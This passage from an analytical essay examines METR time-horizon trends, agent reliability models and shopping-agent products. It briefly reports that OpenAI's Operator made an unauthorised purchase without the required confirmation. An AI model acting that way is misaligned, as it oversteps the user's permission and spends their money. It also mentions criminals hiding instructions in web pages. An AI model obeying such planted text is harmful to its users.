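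The enlarged set also had few tasks that were too hard for Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. With so few tasks that the model fails, there is little evidence of where its success rate drops to one half, and the upper end of the interval is more than twelve times the lower end.

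Kinniment and colleagues therefore added longer and harder tasks for the November update. A doubling time is meaningful only when the models have attempted the same tasks, so it shouldn't be calculated from the headline numbers of successive versions. Going from the earlier 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to the new 27 hours in about nine months would give a doubling time of nearly eight months, not their 3.6. The 12 is also very uncertain. If the true figure was 5.3 hours, at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time would be just under four months.

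Growth has sped up, but by how much depends on the starting year and the tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than any of these but longer than the 89 days that METR had calculated in January for the period since 2024.

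### Extending the line

If the best horizon is 27 hours today and doubles every d months, then after m months it will be

H(m) = 27 × 2^(m/d) hours

Counting from November 2026, this gives:

| Months ahead | d = 3.6 months | d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 | 272 hours | 89 hours |
| 18 | 864 hours | 160 hours |

If the slow rate holds, the best agents in eighteen months would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person a little under a month, which METR counts as 167 hours of work. If the fast rate holds, they would have the same chance on tasks that take a person about five months. METR's data support both rates, depending on how far back one looks.

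Extrapolations of this kind have done fairly well recently. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues expected the horizon to reach one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach one month around September 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would get there by about June 2028, at the early edge of their range.

One can also apply the formula from the time of Suleyman's interview, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at 5.3 hours. Doubling every 196 days would have taken the record to about 19 hours a year later, and doubling every 131 days to about 37 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours falls between them. Doubling every 89 days, the fastest of METR's January rates, would have given about 92 hours, more than three times METR's figure. The test is imperfect because METR changed the tasks during the year, but it suggests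 that the most recent growth rate isn't always the best one to project.

The table's forecasts will be right only if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues wrote that training models specifically to act as agents or using AI to automate AI research could shorten the doubling time, while limits on computing power could lengthen it.

Automating AI research may already be speeding up progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according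 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If the finding is right and the effect keeps growing, even the figures in the table's fast column are too low.

A straight line on a logarithmic chart is a sensible default for extrapolation because it is simple, but the data don't rule out a curve that bends upwards or flattens. The post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the data from METR's January revision. They fit about equally well and give similar results for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

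A time horizon of 864 hours is also much vaguer than one of an hour, because very long tasks may differ in kind from short ones. Cotra points out that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while teams routinely divide month-long projects. If AI managers could split projects among AI workers and keep good records, agents that consistently handled 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and the horizon would no longer mean much. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

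### How far to trust the hours

Most criticism of the chart concerns its vertical axis, which is based on how long tasks take humans. These times are uncertain, but METR's curve treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes that uncertainty in the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, because the times of successful attempts alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

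The logarithm explains why the two results differ so much. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor c, then log(c × h) = log c + log h, so the whole line moves up or down without changing slope. Kwa and colleagues had similarly said that they trusted the slope more than any one model's horizon.

This is reassuring for a long forecast but helps less with a short one, because moving the line up or down changes the date at which it crosses any given level. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current rate and more than eight at the old one. A shift of that size hardly matters over a decade, but it is a large part of an eighteen-month deadline.

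One possible error could change the slope as well. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its time estimates for long tasks are too low, and the error grows with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data and has asked METR for it. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake of its own had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models. It also said that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices because there were fewer tasks that recent models failed.

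A deeper problem is that nobody has an interval scale for ability, on which equal distances stand for equal amounts, as with degrees on a thermometer. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. The time humans take to do a task is measured in equal units, but doubling that time doesn't necessarily double the task's difficulty for an AI, or increase it by the same amount each time.

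*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

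This could mean that some of the rapid growth of 2024 came from models crossing an easy stretch of the scale. In METR's January data, the late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of an hour. But growth did not slow once models were past that stretch. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours, doubling about every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but they count against the idea that the trend was only an effect of the scale.

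### Are the tasks too tidy?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks aren't much like knowledge workers' daily work, even though people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of those workers. Kwa and colleagues concede much of this criticism. They write that real work seldom comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people, limited resources, changing conditions and a need for high reliability.

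METR has several replies. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that agents had improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. They also tested agents on a small set of real changes to METR's own code, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The method therefore carried over to some real work, but only when task length was measured by how long the work took people new to the project.

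METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from benchmarks other than METR's own, often using only a model's overall success rate. On METR's own tasks, estimates made this way were usually within 25 percent of those from the full method. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed in length.

The chart's critic, a Transformer contributor, argued in a reply that many of the human times in those benchmarks are annotators' guesses, that the tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train hard for all of them. Several benchmarks with the same flaws would be expected to agree. That is a fair criticism of the cross-domain study, but it doesn't explain the result on METR's own code, where the tasks were real and the human times were measured, though that experiment's small size is a weakness.

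### Data from inside OpenAI and Google

The writer Ramez Naam made the most direct challenge to the chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026). He compared METR-style horizons with figures on how agents perform in real research work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the METR-style horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's.

Naam's METR-style numbers are estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. The index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. For the best models on 1 September, Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

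The 26.7-hour figure looks too high, because METR's November figure for the best public models is almost the same, 27 hours, but at 50 percent success. If 80 percent horizons are still four to six times shorter, METR's figure at 80 percent would be about 4.5 to 7 hours. That is roughly 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 30 to 45 times Google's 9 minutes, so the gaps of 33 and 41 are about right and the larger ones are probably too high.

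Even then, METR's and OpenAI's task lengths may not be comparable. METR's are based on how long a task would take someone new to the code. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes OpenAI's as estimates of how long a human would take, which depends on how well that person knows the code. If the estimates assume a researcher who already knows it, the 5-to-18-fold difference between METR's maintainers and contractors applies, and the 33-fold gap shrinks to somewhere between 2-fold and 7-fold.

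The choice of 80 percent also widens the gap. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of two or three hours, about ten times shorter than METR's. In real work, some requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions or a missing password. If one request in five fails that way, no agent can complete more than 80 percent of requests, however capable it is or however short the tasks are. Naam discusses impossible tasks in an addendum. METR removes confusing tasks before measuring performance, so its curve contains few failures of this sort.

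Another difference supports Naam's argument. METR's agents work alone, but eWeek reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A horizon that counted those tasks as successes would make the agents look more independent than they are.

Naam's evidence on growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, and a constant difference in how people count hours would not affect a growth rate. This may be partly because researchers gave the agents harder work. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, and a task can become more complex without taking a person longer. Four months is also only about one doubling at METR's current rate. But if the internal horizon keeps lagging through 2027, that will be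 a serious problem for anyone who uses the chart to forecast real work.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, is more cautious than METR's findings at Anthropic. It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. This finding concerns the pace of research as a whole, so it can't confirm a nine-minute horizon, but it is what one would expect if agents still needed frequent help.

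Naam's comparison therefore shows that a horizon measured on clean, self-contained tasks needs to be shortened a lot before anyone applies it to ordinary work, even in software and at the companies that build the models. It does not show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33.

### From software to shopping

The chart is based on software tasks, and applying it to shopping would have given too early a date. Ordering a present takes a person perhaps fifteen minutes. The best models passed a fifteen-minute horizon on software tasks before the spring of 2025, and by the time Suleyman spoke, Opus 4.5 was at more than five hours. With the usual ratio, its 80 percent horizon was about an hour. Yet Microsoft's experimental agents were still buying presents for the wrong people. Either task length is not what makes shopping hard for an agent, or the horizon for shopping is far shorter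 than for software.

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If shopping lagged software by a factor of 100, an invented figure within that range, closing the gap would take 6.6 doublings, or about two years at the current rate and nearly four at the old one. Without a measured horizon for shopping, we can't tell from the software trend whether a forecast of eighteen months allows more than enough time or far too little.

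The rate of improvement may differ as well as the level, since the speed-up that Epoch AI found may be confined to work that a computer can check. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again, but an agent that buys the wrong scarf may get no sign of the mistake until the recipient opens the parcel. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to look for information they hadn't been given.

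Some of the skills behind the trend should carry over to everyday tasks. In samples of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 had got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The o1 failures came from harder tasks, since it had solved more of the easy ones. An agent that stops clicking a broken checkout button and looks for another way to pay is better at shopping, even if it learned to do this on other kinds of tasks.

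Travel planning is probably closer to what the chart measures. Planning a family holiday can take a person several evenings of comparing flights, dates and hotels, so an agent that can keep a long job in order has an advantage. But prices change while the agent works, and other travellers take the last seats. METR's tasks mostly lack such changing conditions.

A longer horizon also doesn't make an agent dependable. Suleyman's own standard for dependability was 99 percent, and Kwa and colleagues did not have enough tasks to measure horizons confidently even at a 95 percent success rate.

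## From working half the time to working reliably

Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time. If the job has 100 steps, a single error ruins it and the errors are independent, the agent finishes the whole job with probability

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

To finish 99 percent of such jobs, it would have to get each step right 99.99 percent of the time. Because errors compound, an agent can do something sensible nearly every time its user looks and still get most long jobs wrong. Compounding also weakens the 99 percent standard that Suleyman gave Rosenberg, which was for single outputs. If a purchase takes thirty outputs, which is only a guess, and each is 99 percent accurate, 74 percent of purchases would go right.

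Real agents can do better than this because they can notice and fix mistakes. An agent that repairs half of its errors before they do any harm finishes 61 percent of the 100-step jobs. One that repairs nine in ten finishes 90 percent, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors. But some errors can't be repaired. If the shop has already shipped the scarf to the wrong address, someone has to call the shop and have another one sent.

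The average error rate also hides differences between jobs. Suppose the agent makes no errors on half of its jobs and gets each step right 98 percent of the time on the other half. It still gets 99 percent of steps right on average, but it finishes 57 percent of the jobs, rather than the 37 percent it would finish if every job had the same error rate.

A step can also get harder just by being part of a longer job. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 100 chains of simple sums in which each answer feeds into the next. The model did each chain eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, and the first 24 steps were identical. It got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the task stopped there, but in only 573 when the task went on. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model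 the correct 24th answer and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell to about that of a short task.

The tests used arithmetic problems rather than everyday tasks, and the model was far weaker than the best ones. But a second model showed a larger effect, and people who use agents can apply the same remedy. They can split a long job into pieces and check the result after each one, provided that someone or something can tell whether it is right.

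### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, used compounding to model METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a skilled person would need. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, this is a constant hazard rate, which radioactive atoms also have.

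Under this assumption, doing a task of length a + b is the same as doing one of length a and then one of length b, so the chances multiply:

p(a + b) = p(a) × p(b)

The only smooth, falling curve with this property is an exponential. If T50 is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the curve is

p(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

and T50 is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord's example is an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work. It has a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice and deliver two.

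To find the longest task that the agent completes at some higher success rate q, set p(t) equal to q and solve for t:

t = T50 × log₂(1/q)

For METR's latest horizon of 27 hours, this gives 8.7 hours at 80 percent reliability, 23 minutes at 99 percent and 2.3 minutes at 99.9 percent. Beyond 99 percent, each additional nine divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord found that the exponential fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. The exponential also offers a possible explanation for why agents fail at long tasks: these contain many subtasks that all have to succeed, and agents are poor at recovering when one fails.

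However, the measured 80 percent horizons are shorter than this model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, but METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The gap is wider for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) relays METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, whereas the model predicts 44 minutes at 80 percent.

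Ord has since abandoned the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another researcher's finding that a slightly more general curve fits better:

p(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, as in the old model. When k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. The fitted values were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. Such agents do better on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon than the constant-hazard model predicts, and worse on shorter tasks, which matter to anyone who wants a dependable agent for small errands.

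The table applies three curves to a 27-hour horizon. The logistic column uses the slope of 0.6 from the worked example of METR's method, and the last column uses a k of 0.6. The two numbers are equal by coincidence, and neither was fitted to the newest models.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Declining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours |
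| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 33 seconds | 2 seconds |

The curves give fairly similar horizons at 80 percent reliability but very different ones at 99 percent. The gap at 99 percent is even wider with the fitted values, which give the declining-hazard curve a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Ord slightly prefers the declining-hazard curve but says the data aren't enough to choose between them, and calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

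METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A few broken tasks would also distort the result. If a setup mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99 percent. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the others, which may be right but is so far an assumption.

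Zhao shows that the declining hazard in METR's curve doesn't establish that agents become steadier as they work. The hazard would also decline if some tasks were harder than others and each had its own constant risk of failure per minute. Attempts at hard tasks would tend to fail early, so those still going after an hour would mostly be at easy tasks, and the overall failure rate would drop even though the risk within each task stayed the same. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.) Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no sign that risk falls within tasks, and found signs that it rises for several of the stronger models. But that result assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, an assumption that failed in the experiment with the sums.

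### Applying the model to six, twelve and eighteen months

Suppose an agent now completes some task half the time, and its half-life doubles every d months. After m months, the constant-hazard model gives a success rate of

p = 2^(−2^(−m/d))

The table compares this with the logistic curve, at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months and at the older one of seven.

| Months ahead | Constant hazard, d = 3.6 | Constant hazard, d = 7 | Logistic, d = 3.6 | Logistic, d = 7 |
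|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 68% | 73% | 63% |
| 12 | 93% | 81% | 88% | 74% |
| 18 | 98% | 89% | 95% | 82% |

With a declining hazard, the eighteen-month figures drop to 92 and 79 percent.

This is faster progress than compounding might suggest. Going from 50 to 93 percent success in a year would turn a demonstration into something many people would use. Once success is common, each doubling of the half-life roughly halves the failure rate.

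No column reaches 99 percent, though. Under the constant-hazard model, reaching it takes 22 months at the fast rate and about three and a half years at the slow rate. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent then takes another year at the fast rate or another two years at the slow rate.

Whether Suleyman's outer deadline is realistic depends heavily on how often Microsoft's shopping agents got a purchase right in December 2025. He never gave a rate, saying only that they didn't always succeed. If they already succeeded four times in five, the constant-hazard model at the fast rate gives a 99.3 percent success rate eighteen months later, and the deadline looks reasonable. If they succeeded half the time, the deadline is several months too early even on the most favourable assumptions.

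The calculation takes its doubling time from software tasks, but shopping may improve at a different rate. It also assumes that better models can remove every failure. Some purchases will fail because of problems like the vague request and the missing password, such as a shop that blocks automated visitors or a user who forgot to mention that Aunt Ruth had moved. If 2 percent of purchases fail that way, agents can't meet a 99 percent standard until shops or users fix some of those problems.

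The calculation may also underestimate the speed of progress. It only accounts for improvements in general models, but a company can also work directly on a particular task. Its engineers can connect the agent to a shop's ordering system, so that it no longer has to find the right button on a screenshot, or add a check that the parcel is going to the person named in the request. A few such changes might remove half the failures within a month. This is the best reason to think that a product team could make progress faster than the trend, and Suleyman was better placed than outsiders to know how many easy fixes were left.

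### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent with a 50 percent success rate might have an even chance of completing each task, or it might always complete the same half of the tasks and always fail the rest. The second kind of agent is much more useful because its owner can learn which tasks to give it.

Two measures tell them apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

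pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and a benchmark reports the average of these over its tasks. For the coin-flip agent, pass@4 is 94 percent and pass^4 is 6 percent. For the agent that always or never succeeds, both are 50.

Pass^k suits errands, because a customer who orders a present every month wants all twelve to arrive.

Real agents fall between the extremes. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at that last third were a coin flip, GPT-5 would succeed at least once in four tries on 65 percent of all the tasks (pass@4) and succeed all four times on 35 percent (pass^4). Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian studied METR's repeated runs more broadly, grouping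 them by AI and task. In 83 percent of the groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

An agent's horizon shrinks when it has to succeed repeatedly, but less than a simple model predicts. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the 50 percent horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.3 times shorter than for one. It would have been four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the chance of failing per minute of task length were constant.

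The gap between the two measures can still be large on hard tasks. Of the 19 long software tasks that Cotra discusses, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about three quarters at least once but only about a fifth every time.

If an agent mostly either can or can't do a given errand, a customer will experience a rise from 50 to 93 percent in the tables above as sudden changes rather than a gradual improvement. Errands that never worked will start working nearly every time, some months earlier than others. One person will find the agent dependable a year before a neighbour with a more demanding shopping list does.

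### Humans as a standard of reliability

People often don't meet Suleyman's 99 percent standard either. In the METR data that Ord plotted, human testers succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half. Their success rate then fell slowly and was still above 20 percent at twelve hours, where a constant hazard would have reduced it to about 0.4 percent. The fitted k for humans is 0.37, well below that of the agents. If a human and an agent had the same 50 percent horizon, the agent would therefore do better on shorter tasks and the human on longer ones. The agent would succeed on 84 percent of tasks a tenth of that length, compared with 74 percent for the human, and on 6 percent of tasks ten times that length, compared with 20 percent for the human.

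In *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a commentator uses this human curve as the bar and measures the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than METR's testers. Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50 percent horizon over the same period. By this measure, AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027.

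The idea is sensible, since an employer choosing between a person and an agent should care which fails more often. But a contractor given unfamiliar code and a time limit may simply give up, so the resulting curve is weak evidence of how reliably people do their own jobs. It is even weaker evidence of how reliably they run errands. When people buy presents, they succeed somewhere near 99 percent of the time, so an agent has to be far more reliable at shopping than at software before it matches the person it works for.

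### When delegation pays

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what a failure costs. Let v be what the user gains when the agent succeeds, compared with doing the task in person, and c what the user loses when it fails. Delegating pays on average if

p × v − (1 − p) × c > 0

which rearranges to

p > c / (v + c)

Choosing and ordering a present might take a user half an hour. If saving that time is worth $10 to the user, and a wrong present costs $40 in postage, a second order and embarrassment, the agent is worth using when it succeeds more than 40/50, or 80 percent, of the time. If the failure can't be fixed before Christmas and the user would pay $190 to avoid it, the threshold rises to 95 percent. A threshold of 99 percent means that a failure costs 99 times what a success saves. That is plausible for booking the only flight that reaches a wedding in time, but it seems high for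 an ordinary present such as a scarf.

Asking for permission changes the sum. Suppose the user looks over each basket before paying, at a cost of a, and catches a share r of the mistakes, after which the user does the shopping in person. Only the uncaught mistakes cost c, so delegating pays if

p > ((1 − r) × c + a) / (v + (1 − r) × c)

If the check takes three minutes, worth $1, and catches nine mistakes in ten, the success rate the agent needs in the $40 case falls from 80 percent to 36 percent. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be worth using, as long as it asks for approval before acting. This is probably why companies release agents that do this.

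The user pays for this in autonomy, and the price is easy to work out. Checking is worth its cost as long as the mistakes it prevents cost more than the checking does, so the user should stop only when

p > 1 − a / (r × c)

which here is 97 percent. Between 80 and 97 percent, this user would be better off with an autonomous agent than with none, but better off still with a supervised one. On the constant-hazard model at the fast rate, an agent that now succeeds half the time would pass 80 percent in six months and 97 percent in about seventeen.

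People who check carelessly reach the second threshold sooner. If a tired person clicking "approve" catches only three mistakes in ten, checking stops being worth the dollar it costs once the agent succeeds 92 percent of the time. Agents can also act without asking for permission. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which OpenAI's Operator made an unauthorised purchase without getting the required confirmation.

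OpenAI's own use of agents is consistent with this arithmetic. According to Fortune (2026), several of its teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. A wrong answer to one of these problems wastes a few minutes. On jobs of four to eight hours, where a mistake wastes most of a day, most successes still involve a person stepping in.

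An agent that could predict its own mistakes could provide most of both benefits by buying the easy presents alone and asking about the doubtful ones. Its stated confidence would have to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong, a property researchers call discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved in recent models on customer-service tasks, but not on a broader set of assistant tasks, where it had worsened in some of the newest models.

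### Tests of consistency

That study is the most thorough attempt so far to measure reliability separately from average success. Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative who talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

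Each model did each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data, to see which changes caused failures. They also asked the agents how confident they were.

Over 24 months of releases, average accuracy rose a lot, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team guesses that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

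Newer models did improve in some ways. Their confidence matched their results better, and they broke the airline's rules less often. They coped well with broken tools. Rewording a request hurt many models' performance more than a failed tool did, although the newest models were modestly better at this too. When agents did break rules on τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

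So consistency has not risen as fast as average accuracy. But the way the study scores consistency makes the contrast look starker than a customer would find it. For a task that an agent completes a share p of the time, the score is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time, so an agent that fails every task also scores 1. For example, an old model might always solve 30 tasks in 100 and never solve the others, while a new one always solves 60 and solves each of the other 40 four times in five. The consistency score falls from 1 to 0.74, while pass^5, the chance of five successes in a row, rises from 30 to 73 percent. The researchers designed the score this way to separate reliability from capability. A customer who wants presents to arrive cares about both, so pass^k is the better guide.

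METR's data look more hopeful. Ord notes that in its original study the 80 percent horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50 percent horizon every 212, so the tasks that agents do fairly reliably were growing longer as quickly as the ones they do half the time. If that held everywhere, agents should become steadily more reliable on a fixed set of tasks such as GAIA's as their horizons grow longer than those tasks. GAIA's flat results are partly due to the scoring, since the score falls when agents go from never completing a task to usually completing it. The results may also mean that the software trend carries over poorly to open-ended browsing. METR's 80 percent is also an average over tasks and doesn't require agents to succeed at any one task every time.

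As of late 2026, AI agents' average scores on customer service benchmarks are high. *XYEval* (2026), published in September, reports that five models scored between 86 and 91 percent under ordinary conditions on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. On the original τ-bench, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the older GPT-4o succeeded 61 percent of the time on one try and succeeded on all eight of eight tries 25 percent of the time. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2 percent, so there were some tasks GPT-4o could do dependably. The two benchmarks differ, so comparing 61 percent with 91 percent gives only a rough sense of progress.

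The same models did much worse when the request included a misleading suggestion about how to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 held up best, dropping from 89 to 79 percent. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the highest ordinary score, fell from 91 to 67, and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 86 to 54. Customers often have wrong theories about their own problems, so an agent that scores 90 percent with clear requests may succeed only about half the time with muddled ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may be harder to mislead.

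AI is further behind on office work, at least on difficult tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much remote work AI can automate. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a similar aim and contains more than 1,000 tasks from 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. In June 2026, the mainstream combinations of models and software had an average full pass rate below 1 percent on its hardest tier.

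A full pass is a strict standard. In *AgentTime* (2026), the checker for each task gives partial credit between 0 and 1, but only a score of exactly 1 passes. If a report has to satisfy twenty separate checks and the agent meets each one 95 percent of the time, the report passes in full only 36 percent of the time. The average also includes weaker models, and models have advanced a good deal since June. The figure means that a person had to finish the job, but agents could still be useful for such work.

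Some failures have nothing to do with a task's difficulty. An error at the last step can undo a long job, which is the simplest form of compounding error. In the *AgentTime* experiments, which covered three agents and a wide range of benchmarks, 56 runs left nothing to grade because the agent hadn't saved its answer or the answer was lost when the run ended.

None of these tests could confirm that an agent had reached 99 percent. To be 95 percent confident, an evaluator would have to see 299 successes in a row, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. The Princeton team's 26 airline tasks, run five times each, make 130 attempts. A perfect score would support a success rate of about 97.7 percent, and less in practice, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. METR's automatic scoring adds further doubt, because METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge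 the whole result and not only whether it passes the tests. A company that has run its shopping agent a million times could check its reliability from its own logs by counting how many customers returned what the agent bought.

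## From a reliable agent to everyday use

Once an agent works reliably, a company still has to sell it at a price people will pay, and shops have to accept its orders. Banks and payment firms have to settle how it pays and who bears the loss when it buys the wrong thing. Someone has to protect it from fraud, including instructions that criminals hide in web pages. Then people have to trust it with their money and use it often enough to form a habit.

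The company that builds the agent controls its release and much of its protection against fraud. Retailers, card networks, courts and customers control the rest. These steps can overlap, so the total wait may be shorter than the sum of their durations. If agents took one year to become cheap and, over the same period, three years to gain access to shops, buyers would wait three years, not four. So far, agents have become cheaper quickly, while the other steps have taken longer.

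### The products, from Operator to Muse

| Agent | Released | How it shopped | Where, and at what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | January 2025 | clicked through websites in a remote browser; the user took over to log in and pay | United States, $200 a month |
| Microsoft's Copilot Actions | by July 2025 | much the same, with an alert before it bought anything | United States, paying subscribers |
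| Perplexity's Comet | July 2025 | worked in a browser on the user's own computer | $200 a month at first, free from October 2025 |
| Meta's Muse | September 2026 | works in a browser in Meta's cloud, even after the user closes the app; asks before it pays | United States, then Canada; free, $20 or $100 a month |

The price of a shopping agent fell from $200 a month to nothing in under nine months. Shopping agents took another year to reach a large audience. Muse came out on 8 September 2026 and had 730,000 downloads within five days (Deutscher, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse agent from shopping on users' behalf*, 2026). By late October it had passed 10 million, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026). Muse was on sale in two countries at that point, although Meta advertises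 it as built for everyone.

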